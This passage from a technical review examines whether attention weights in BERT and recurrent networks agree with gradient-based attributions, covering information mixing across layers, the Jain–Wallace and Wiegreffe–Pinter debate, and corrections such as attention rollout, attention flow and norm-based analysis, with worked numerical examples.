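As in the one-layer model of Lopardo and colleagues, the attention weight multiplies the whole bracket, which differs between tokens only through $v_j - o_i$. For two tokens to swap ranks, their brackets must differ by a larger factor than their attention weights. A token with a weight of 0.05 outranks one with a weight of 0.30 only if its bracket is more than six times as large. Attention weights in a row often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so the ranking mostly stays the same.

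The position $i$ itself needs separate treatment, because $e_i$ also determines the query. Changing the query changes every score in the row at once, which adds a third term:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m a_{im} (v_m - o_i)\, k_m^\top W_Q$$

This term does not have $a_{ii}$ as a factor. The head's output at position $i$ can therefore depend strongly on the vector there even when the head gives that position almost no weight, because the vector determines where the head's attention goes. The term vanishes if all the attention is on one position, since $o_i$ then equals that position's value vector. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) derives the same three terms in a study of how strongly attention can amplify small changes in its input.

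A small attention head shows both effects. Suppose every vector is a single number, the three positions have embeddings 2, 1 and 0, and $W_V$, $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $d$ are all 1. The third position has a query of 1, which comes entirely from its bias. Its scores for the three positions are 2, 1 and 0, its attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its output is 1.58. Without the query term, the three gradients are 0.95, 0.10 and −0.05, and the Pearson correlation between their shares and the attention weights is 0.98. The query term adds 0.42 to the third gradient, raising it to 0.37, which is above the second, and the correlation falls to 0.84.

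The query term matters much less for rank correlations in longer texts. At the study's median length of 34 tokens, it affects only one of the 34 entries. Even if it moved that entry from last place to first and left the others in perfect order, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.83. The Pearson correlation is more sensitive to this term because a single large gradient can dominate it. This may partly explain why the within-head Spearman correlations are higher than the Pearson ones.

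Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the gradient being a first-order approximation. The derivation traces all of it to how the attention weights respond to the embeddings, because agreement would be perfect if the weights were fixed. Heads with nearly uniform attention should have the lowest correlations, because small differences between the brackets can then outweigh the differences in attention. This may explain the two heads with correlations below 0.7, but the study doesn't examine them separately.

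High agreement within a head is therefore close to an algebraic identity. It would be about as high if BERT had learned something useless, provided that the attention weights varied enough. It is also weak evidence about predictions, because the calculation includes neither the final score nor anything above the head, and the model in the study had no classifier for MNLI.

The near-identity also weakens the conclusion Pascual and colleagues drew from the result. They treated attention as known and took the high correlation as validation of Hidden Token Attribution, which they then used to trace heads back to the input. But a gradient within a single head correlates highly with attention almost automatically, so the correlation is little evidence that the method is accurate across eleven more layers.

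### Why the correlation falls with depth

Information mixing is the natural explanation for the fall, and Brunner and colleagues had already measured it. They ran the same pretrained BERT-base on 408 pairs of possible paraphrases from MRPC, averaging 58 tokens. For each hidden embedding, they computed the gradient share of the input token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. They found very similar results on MNLI.

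A share of 10.7% is small, but it is about six times the 1.7% that each token would have if all 58 contributed equally. Usually no other token contributes more. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor to its hidden embedding. By layer 6, another token contributed more in 18% of cases, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

These figures seem to conflict with another result in the same paper. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each hidden embedding back into the input embedding at its position, then found the nearest input token in the same text by cosine distance. In the last layer, this identified the correct token 93% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for guessing. This could be taken as support for reading attention as a relation between words, since the word "good" can still be identified from the vector at its position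 after twelve layers.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The map can recover a token from any pattern in the 768 numbers that distinguishes that token from the other 57 or so in the text. A small part of the vector could be enough, and the rest could hold context. The gradient share depends on how all 768 numbers respond to all of the tokens. Brunner and colleagues suggest that a token can gather context and keep the essence of the original word, though they consider the relation between the two an open question.

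These results also show that a word can be recovered even when it is not the largest contributor. If another token contributes more in 30% of cases but recovery fails in only 7%, then at least 23% of tokens are recoverable despite contributing less than another token.

Being able to recover a word from its hidden embedding doesn't show what a head uses, either. The part that identifies the word may be lost when the head's value matrix reduces the embedding from 768 numbers to 64. We can safely say that a late head attends to the position of "good" and that this position still identifies the word. But the 93% figure doesn't support the further claim that the head's output depends mainly on "good".

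### Uneven mixing

Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights of .1, .2 and .7. Earlier layers have mixed the input tokens, so the hidden embeddings at these positions have the following composition:

| Position | Attention weight | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1 | .8 | .1 | .1 |
| 2 | .2 | .1 | .8 | .1 |
| 3 | .7 | .5 | .4 | .1 |

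Token 1's contribution to the head's output is the sum of its share at each position times the attention weight there, which is $.1 \times .8 + .2 \times .1 + .7 \times .5 = .45$. The same calculation gives .45 for token 2 and .10 for token 3. The Pearson correlation between the attention weights (.1, .2, .7) and the input contributions (.45, .45, .10) is about −0.99. Token 3 contributes the least even though position 3 has the largest attention weight.

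The attention weight is accurate within the head, since the vector at position 3 does make up 70% of the average, but that vector comes mostly from tokens 1 and 2.

It is tempting to conclude that any heavy mixing destroys the correlation, but this is false. Suppose that every hidden embedding keeps the same share $p$ of its own token and divides the rest equally among the other $n - 1$ tokens. The contribution of token $j$ is then

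$$c_j = p\, a_j + \frac{1-p}{n-1}(1 - a_j)$$

This is a straight line in $a_j$ with a positive slope whenever $p$ is greater than $1/n$, so the Pearson correlation is then exactly 1. With $p = .8$ and the attention weights from the example, the contributions are (.17, .24, .59). With $p = .4$ they are (.31, .32, .37), which are nearly equal but still perfectly correlated with attention. The correlation becomes undefined only when $p$ is one third, where every hidden embedding is the same blend.

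The low own-token shares that Brunner and colleagues measured cannot by themselves explain the fall in correlation. If mixing were perfectly even, an own-token share of 10.7% would still leave the correlation at 1. The correlation falls only if mixing is uneven, with some positions keeping more of their own token than others, or absorbing much more from some tokens than from the rest.

The same amount of unevenness lowers the correlation more when mixing is heavy. In a text of 58 tokens, the slope of the line would be 0.29 with the median own-token share after layer 1, 0.13 with the share after layer 6 and 0.09 with the share after layer 12. If, purely for illustration, the attention weights had a standard deviation of 0.05 and uneven mixing shifted the contributions by unrelated amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the Pearson correlations would be about 0.83, 0.54 and 0.42. They fall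 because the effect of attention shrinks while the unevenness stays the same, so the unevenness increasingly determines which tokens contribute most.

This calculation treats contributions as shares that add up, but real gradients are matrices, and the effects that reach a head by different routes can partly cancel. The calculation also assumes that the unevenness is unrelated to attention. In the three-token example they are related, because the position with the most attention has kept the least of its own token, and this is how the correlation can become negative.

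There is good evidence that BERT mixes information from input tokens unevenly. Brunner and colleagues found that nearby tokens contribute more to a hidden embedding than distant ones at every depth, although distant tokens gain influence in later layers. From layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs mostly keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and conjunctions do. [CLS] and [SEP] keep a high share of their own input at first, but that share falls sharply in layer 4. [CLS] draws most on the words around the [SEP] between the two sentences, rather than on the tokens nearest to it, probably because BERT's pretraining included judging from [CLS] whether the second sentence followed the first.

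### What [SEP] holds

[SEP] may be the most important real case of position 3 in the example. In some heads, almost every position gives most of its attention to [SEP] and [CLS], which appears as vertical stripes in a plot of the weights. When Pascual and colleagues plotted the gradient shares of the input tokens for such heads, the stripes faded. They conclude that [SEP] positions store general context, so a head that attends to [SEP] in a middle layer collects content from the whole text. Since [SEP] alone can dominate a Pearson correlation, this could explain much of the fall.

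"General" may be too strong, because in the one example of a [SEP] that Brunner and colleagues traced through the layers, it drew mostly on [CLS] and nearby tokens. A rival explanation for the attention [SEP] gets is that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. Brunner and colleagues favour this explanation for the middle layers, where they found that the peak of attention on [SEP] has no effect on the output. However, their texts ran to 128 tokens, long enough for different attention weights to give the same result.

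Gradient norms cannot distinguish a head that collects context from [SEP] from one that is in effect switched off. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on [SEP], where the value vector is close to zero. The head then outputs almost nothing. But the gradient with respect to the [SEP] embedding is still large, because the derivative multiplies $W_V$ by 0.9 whatever the value vector is. When this gradient is traced back to the input, the tokens whose information is mixed into [SEP] receive large shares of it, even though they currently contribute almost nothing to the head's output. Confirming that heads collect context from [SEP] would require a measure that includes the size of the value vector there.

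Pascual and colleagues found that one kind of attention pattern still appeared when they traced attribution back to the input tokens. In some heads, each position attends mainly to its own sentence, which produces square blocks in the plot, and the gradient shares of the input tokens show the same blocks up to layer 4. This would be expected if the first layers mix content mainly within each sentence, because a head that attends to one sentence would still draw on that sentence's words, however thoroughly they had mixed with each other. So in the first four layers, attention can be a fair guide to which sentence a head draws on when it is already a poor guide to which word. The blocks disappear after layer 4, as later heads draw on both sentences.

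### The objection that gradients are only local

All of the input-to-head results depend on gradients being a good measure of what reaches a head, but gradients only capture the effect of small changes to the input. A token with an attention weight of 0.001 has a tiny gradient in that head, unless it is at the query position. Yet replacing it with a different word might produce a key that receives half of the attention.

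Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, argue that this makes gradient-based explanations of transformers unreliable, and they trace the problem to attention heads and layer normalization. They test whether the scores passed back through a component add up to the scores that entered it from above, and for gradient times input they do not. With a variance of 1 and the usual small stabilizing constant set to 0.001, only 0.1% of the total would remain after passing back through one layer normalization. This is because layer normalization largely cancels any rescaling of its input, and gradient times input measures the effect of such a rescaling.

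This result applies less directly to Hidden Token Attribution, because a gradient norm covers changes in every direction and the shares sum to 1 by construction. The worry about locality still applies and could affect the conclusion about depth. Within a head, the gradient passes through one softmax. In the input-to-head comparison at layer 12, it also passes through eleven earlier layers, each with its own softmax functions, normalizations and feed-forward block. Part of the fall in correlation could therefore occur because the gradient describes the model less accurately with depth, and only the rest because of mixing.

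As a remedy, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalization as constants, then compute gradient times input as usual. This improved their explanations of predictions in most of their tests, but treating the attention weights as constants would leave nothing to test in the within-head comparison.

Some evidence for mixing doesn't use gradients. Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover the neighbouring input tokens from a hidden embedding. This worked, though much less well than recovering the token at the same position, so the embeddings contain content from other words. The three-token example makes no local approximation either, because it is entirely linear. The claim that attention to a position differs from attention to a word is therefore well supported, though the specific numbers, such as a median below 0.25 in the last four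 layers, are less certain.

### Integrated gradients inside a layer

Integrated gradients are less local than a plain gradient. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies them inside a single layer of BERT-base. For a given position, it moves all the vectors entering the layer from the baseline to their actual values and measures the distance between a head's initial and final outputs. Integrated gradients divide this distance among the input positions in shares that sum to 1. A second calculation divides the change in the layer's final output among the 12 heads. Multiplying the two sets of shares and summing over heads gives each position's contribution to the next hidden embedding.

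Suzuki and colleagues checked this two-step result against integrated gradients computed for the whole layer at once, using 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. The choice of baseline mattered much more for the attention step than for the second step. Switching between the two best baselines for the second step changed the average distance between the two results by about 0.001 at most. The smallest distance was 0.214, when both the attention step and the whole-layer calculation used the embedding of the position being explained as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. They warn against ranking these two figures because the baseline also changes the scale.

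For the dispute about attention, this replaces the problem of locality with the problem of choosing a baseline. With the baseline that gave the distance of 0.214, a position that serves as its own baseline never changes, so its contribution to itself is zero by construction and has to be estimated separately. One of the two estimates that Suzuki and colleagues offer uses the attention weight the position gives to itself. A study that correlated scores that use this estimate with attention would find some agreement simply because the scores were partly computed from attention weights.

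Suzuki and colleagues do not report a correlation between their scores and attention weights. Within a head, there is reason to expect it to be lower than the correlation for plain gradients. With either baseline, every position starts with the same vector, so all the keys are equal and attention is uniform. The scores therefore average over a path from uniform attention to the actual weights, while plain gradients reflect only the end of that path. A lower correlation would mean that a position's importance to the head differs depending on whether the actual input is compared with a blank input or a slightly altered one. It would not show that the weights misdescribe the average the head computes.

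Their paper also plots the contributions in every layer for one sentence, about a firm's falling income. Near the input, the contributions to each position come mainly from itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, "a decline of 19%", later in the sentence, contributes more to the words "The firm's drop in net", and in the last layers the contributions spread across the whole sentence. This is consistent with mixing that broadens with depth, but it is a single example, and Suzuki and colleagues say they have not quantified the trend.

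Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, present a similarly named method from the same year. It computes integrated gradients of a class score with respect to each layer's hidden embeddings and combines them with gradients of the attention weights. It measures what matters to the prediction rather than what a head draws on. In a case study of the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing", using a BERT-base fine-tuned on film reviews, the relevance scores peaked at layers 8 and 12 while the average attention to [CLS] stayed fairly stable. Mersha and Kalita take this as a sign that changes in the hidden embeddings drive the prediction more than changes in attention do. One sentence is weak evidence for that. Also, the classifier uses only the hidden embedding of [CLS], and the attention that other positions give to [CLS] doesn't show which words [CLS] draws on.

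## The view that disagreement with gradients shows attention does not explain predictions

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They compared attention weights with how strongly the prediction depended on each input word, found weak agreement, and concluded that attention does not explain predictions. The high within-head correlations that Pascual and colleagues later found in BERT don't contradict this finding, because Jain and Wallace measured dependence from input to prediction rather than within a head.

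Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. If very different weights give the same output, a heatmap of the alternative weights is an equally plausible explanation, even though it highlights different words.

### The correlations in recurrent networks

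Jain and Wallace's main model processes a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words once in each direction and produces a hidden state for each word. One attention layer weights the hidden states, and a classifier predicts from their weighted average. They trained this model on seven text classification datasets, on questions about CNN news stories, on three sets of short artificial stories with questions (bAbI), and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For contrast, they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which computes each word's hidden state from that word alone.

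The gradient score is the absolute value of the derivative of the model's output with respect to the word's entry in a list that has a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the embedding's gradient, so the score is the absolute value of gradient times input. The second measure, leave-one-out, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities after deleting a word and rerunning the model.

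The table gives mean Kendall correlations for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differed:

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
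| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank 70% of word pairs in the same order. A correlation of 0.08 means 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because each hidden state can depend on every word in the text, while a heatmap shows its weight as belonging to one word. This is information mixing in a single encoder. With the attention weights held fixed, as in their experiments, the gradient score of word $t$ in a two-class model is proportional to

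$$\left| \sum_s a_s\, w \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\, x_t \right|$$

where $h_s$ is the hidden state at position $s$, $a_s$ its attention weight, $x_t$ the embedding of word $t$ and $w$ the classifier's weights. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ can have a large score through the hidden states of other positions, even if its own position has a tiny weight. With the averaging encoder, only the term for $s = t$ remains. Leaving out biases, the score is then proportional to $a_t\,|w \cdot h_t|$.

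High agreement therefore follows partly from how the averaging encoder works, much as it does within a BERT head. But fixing the attention weights does not fully explain the difference between the encoders. Leave-one-out lets the model recompute its attention, and the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was still about 0.375 higher on average for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM.

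Noise is unlikely to explain all of the weak agreement, since gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention did with either. The one exception was SNLI, where attention agreed with leave-one-out at least as well as gradients did. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth, and they admitted that any threshold for a sufficient correlation is subjective. They also left open the possibility that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that the rest of the ranking hides this agreement.

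For the second property, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. Texts in which the model detected diabetes were an exception, because a few words in the hospital record determined the prediction, and moving attention away from those words changed it.

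### Removing what attention ranks highest

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. The test sets some weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1 and checks whether the predicted class changes. Serrano and Smith ran it on 24 models, trained on one topic dataset and three review datasets with five or ten classes.

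One study first tested models that attend to whole sentences by removing one sentence at a time. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class.

They then ranked items in two ways, by attention weight and by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. They removed items from the top of each ranking until the class changed, reasoning that a better ranking needs fewer removals. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it did better on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often did slightly better still.

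The arithmetic of removal shows why the size of a weight is not enough. Removing item $t$ from the weighted average $o$ and rescaling the other weights changes a linear class score by

$$\frac{a_t}{1 - a_t}\; w \cdot (o - h_t)$$

The attention weight determines only the first factor. The second depends on whether the item pushes the score up or down, which the gradient with respect to the weight, $w \cdot h_t$, captures.

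Suppose a film review praises a "great" cast and "wonderful" music but criticizes a "bad" script. The three words have attention weights of .40, .25 and .35, and contribute +1, +2 and −1 to the score for "positive", weighted by attention. The score is .55. Removing words in order of attention deletes "great" and then "bad", which leaves "wonderful" with all the weight and raises the score to 2. Removing them in order of the gradient deletes "wonderful" and then "great", and the score falls to −1. Attention does worse on this test because it ranks "bad" second, even though "bad" lowered the score.

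The test therefore favours rankings with a sign, which a critic could call unfair to attention, since its weights are only meant to measure size. The missing sign cannot explain the whole result, because attention weights also have no sign in models without an encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours also changed their decisions after fewer removals than models that mixed the whole text. Information mixing again seems to be much of the problem, even though the test doesn't involve tracing the vectors back to words.

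Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their comparison is of a fourth kind, because they took gradients with respect to the attention weights themselves. They found that these gradients can predict the effect of removing a weight better than the weight's size does, which is different from measuring how attention correlates with the gradients of input words.

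### Using a method built for the question

Bastings and Filippova argue, without relying on any correlation, that people who cite attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient methods, erasure and relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer) address that question directly. They take into account the whole computation from the input embeddings to the prediction. An attention weight describes one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix information from different input words.

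They also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could report the gradients instead. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

This is the strongest argument against using attention to identify important words, because even a high correlation would not refute it. Lopardo and colleagues support it with a case from their one-layer model. If the classifier's weights cancel a token's value vector, that token contributes nothing to the score through its value, however large its attention weight.

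The argument applies only to using attention to explain predictions. Bastings and Filippova consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research subject, and they accept that attention may suit other users and purposes. They do not endorse any particular alternative, and the alternatives also have faults. Gradient methods disagree with one another, and deleting a word to measure its importance can change the prediction merely because the damaged sentence looks unlike the training data.

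### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the use of alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, after training, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second set of weights with the same output doesn't make the first one false. A two-class model reduces all the weights of a long review to a single number, which many combinations of weights can produce. In their view, attention provides an explanation, but not the only one.

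They proposed four tests, which they ran on Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM with two-class datasets.

The first test replaces learned attention with uniform weights and retrains the model. Performance, measured by the F1 score (at most 1), fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for the hockey and baseball posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets, which include the sports posts, from further tests because they argued that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. The sports posts had the lowest correlation in Jain and Wallace's results, but the other dropped dataset had correlations of 0.35 to 0.42, so an unneeded attention layer does not always disagree with gradients.

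The second test measures how much attention varies when the same model is trained from eight random starting points. It varied little for short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients' records less surprising.

The third test gives fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, the simple network should perform better with them. These were its F1 scores:

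| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. It is a complete model, trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69. On long film reviews, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original model's. So different weights can support the same predictions even when a single model has to produce them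 all, but they cannot be as extreme as Jain and Wallace's without changing the predictions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend this adversary to question answering and sentence-pair tasks, but the adversary failed to produce different weights on them.

The reply weakens the argument from alternative weights more than the argument from correlation. Only the third test is relevant to the correlation argument, because it shows that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But weights that help a second network may not describe how the first one reached its decision.

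Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that attention explains predictions poorly in tasks with one text, where it only acts as a gate on each word, and well in tasks with two texts. When they made the attention weights uniform in training and testing, their recurrent model lost 1.0 point of accuracy on short film reviews and 41.8 points on SNLI, which uses pairs of sentences.

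The second figure overstates the difference between the tasks, because in that model the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. With uniform weights it has no effect, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about chance for three labels. A task can also depend on attention without the weights agreeing with gradients. Question answering depended heavily on attention in these experiments but had some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results.

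### Making the hidden states less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, looked for the cause in the hidden states. If all the hidden states of a text point in nearly the same direction, their weighted average barely depends on the weights. They measured this similarity by conicity, the mean cosine between each hidden state and the average hidden state. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs on 14 tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions.

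They then trained a "Diversity LSTM" by adding conicity to the loss, so that the model had to predict well and keep its hidden states apart. Conicity fell by 71% to 93%, and accuracy stayed within 8% of the ordinary model's in relative terms. These are some of the Pearson correlations between attention and gradients:

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.71 | 0.83 |
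| Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Question paraphrases | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase in correlation of about 65%, but more than half of that comes from two datasets with very low starting values, the paraphrases and the two-fact stories. The mean correlation over all 14 datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.76, an increase of 40%, and the median dataset gained about 31%. This is still a large change for one added term in the loss, and it suggests that disagreement with gradients depends on the model and is not inherent in attention. However, less similar hidden states don't always help, as the SNLI results show.

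The result shows that a developer who wants readable attention weights can train for them. It doesn't show that attention explains the ordinary LSTM's predictions, because the Diversity LSTM is a different model. The ordinary LSTM's correlation of 0.72 on the sports posts is far above the Kendall correlations of 0.08 to 0.13 that Jain and Wallace found there, so the choice of coefficient may account for some of the apparent disagreement between attention and gradients.

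### What carries over to BERT

The objection about mixing is stronger for BERT. A BiLSTM mixes words in one encoder before its only attention layer, while the last attention layer of BERT-base works on embeddings that eleven layers have mixed. BERT's attention weights also lack a sign, and the case for using a method designed to explain predictions still applies. Choosing among 144 heads is a further difficulty. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which heads with large attention weights were not necessarily the most important for performance.

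The 2019 correlations for the BiLSTM do not apply directly to BERT. In the BiLSTM, everything the classifier uses passes through one set of attention weights, so it is reasonable to expect those weights to reflect the prediction. In BERT, a layer's weights describe one of twelve steps, and residual connections carry vectors past every step. The nearest equivalent to the BiLSTM's attention is the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention weights. A low correlation in layer 5 is weaker evidence against attention, because nobody should expect one middle layer to account for the whole prediction. Fixing the attention weights while computing gradients is also ambiguous in BERT, because fixing them in one layer can give different gradients from fixing them in all twelve.

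The finding that altering attention weights has little effect applies only partly to BERT. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a fine-tuned BERT in progressively more layers, its accuracy dropped substantially, even on single-text tasks. Their explanation is that each weight in BERT depends on two positions, so it can't be a simple gate on one word. But a trained model may depend on weights that its task doesn't require. In their recurrent network, uniform weights lowered the score on long film reviews by 0.8 points when the network was trained with them, and by 6.3 points when they replaced learned weights after training. Neely and colleagues likewise found that DistilBERT can classify long film reviews almost as well with uniform attention.

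Sarpong and Commey still give the existence of alternative weights as the main mathematical criticism of attention maps in transformers. In BERT, different weights can give a head exactly the same output when a text has more than 64 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since the head's trained queries and keys might never produce those alternative weights.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested their remedy only on LSTMs, so it is unclear whether it would work in BERT. Brunner and colleagues could recover the original token from most of BERT's final embeddings, so the embeddings are not interchangeable, but they could still point in similar directions.

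## The view that corrected attention does agree with gradients

Mohankumar and colleagues brought attention closer to gradients by training a different model. Other researchers correct the attention score without changing the model. They claim that a raw attention weight captures only part of what BERT computes, so it should agree only weakly with gradients, and that agreement rises as one adds the missing parts to the score.

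An attention weight in layer 12 does not account for the eleven layers below it, or for the value vectors it multiplies, the residual connections, the layer normalizations and the feed-forward block in its own layer. Most tests of corrected scores are input-to-prediction comparisons that use the last layer's [CLS] row.

### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout treats attention weights as the shares in which each layer passes on content. If [CLS] takes 30% of its content from the position of "good" in layer 2, and that position took 40% of its content from "not" in layer 1, then 12% of [CLS] comes from "not" by this route. Rollout adds up all such routes, which amounts to multiplying matrices:

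$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} M_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = A_\ell\, \tilde A_{\ell-1}, \qquad \tilde A_1 = A_1$$

Here $M_\ell$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Each is multiplied by one half on the assumption that the heads and the residual connection contribute equally.

A hypothetical model with two layers and three tokens has these attention weights. Only the [CLS] row matters in layer 2.

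| Layer and position | To [CLS] | To "not" | To "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | .8 | .1 | .1 |
| Layer 1, "not" | .2 | .4 | .4 |
| Layer 1, "good" | .1 | .8 | .1 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | .2 | .2 | .6 |

Halving every weight and adding one half on the diagonal turns the rows of layer 1 into (.90, .05, .05), (.10, .70, .20) and (.05, .40, .55), and the row of layer 2 into (.60, .10, .30). The rollout score of "not" is then

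$$.60 \times .05 + .10 \times .70 + .30 \times .40 = .22$$

The same sum gives .215 for "good" and .565 for [CLS]. In layer 2, raw attention to "good" is three times the attention to "not", but rollout gives the two words almost the same score because the position of "good" already contained much of "not".

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a token's score is the most that could flow between it and [CLS]. For "not", the three routes carry .05, .10 and .30, for a total of .45. The routes for "good" carry the same amounts, so flow gives both words the same score. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar pattern in real sentences, where flow spread its scores over a set of important tokens and rollout was more focused. Flow is also slow to compute, because in deeper models the routes share pipes and finding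 the maximum takes an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their small six-layer transformer, which reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They compared the last layer's scores with input gradients and with an erasure test called blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also computed the gradient correlations for a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. These are the mean Spearman correlations:

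| Score | Verb model, gradients | Verb model, blank-out | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

In the verb model, tracing attention back to the input clearly improves its agreement with both blank-out and gradients, but much more with blank-out. The correction barely works in DistilBERT, which matters more for BERT. All three scores there stay below 0.15 in every layer reported, and with 100 sentences the differences between them are about as large as the sampling error.

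Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that rollout gives the same scores for every class. It also uses no negative numbers, so contributions that should cancel add up instead, and irrelevant tokens can get high scores. Their own method multiplies each attention map by its gradient for the chosen class and by a relevance score passed back from the output, keeps only the positive values, and then combines layers much as rollout does. This makes the explanation specific to a class, but it also puts gradients into the score, so a high correlation between the score and gradients would be weak evidence about attention.

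### The length of the value vectors

Rollout still works with raw attention weights inside each layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argue that these are only half of what determines a head's output. A large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. Their norm-based analysis measures the length of each weighted vector, after the matrix $W_O$ that follows the heads has transformed it:

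$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and a word a weight of 0.1, but their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5. Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.45 for [SEP] and 0.50 for the word. For a whole layer, one adds the weighted vectors from all heads and then takes the length of the sum, so heads that add larger vectors count for more.

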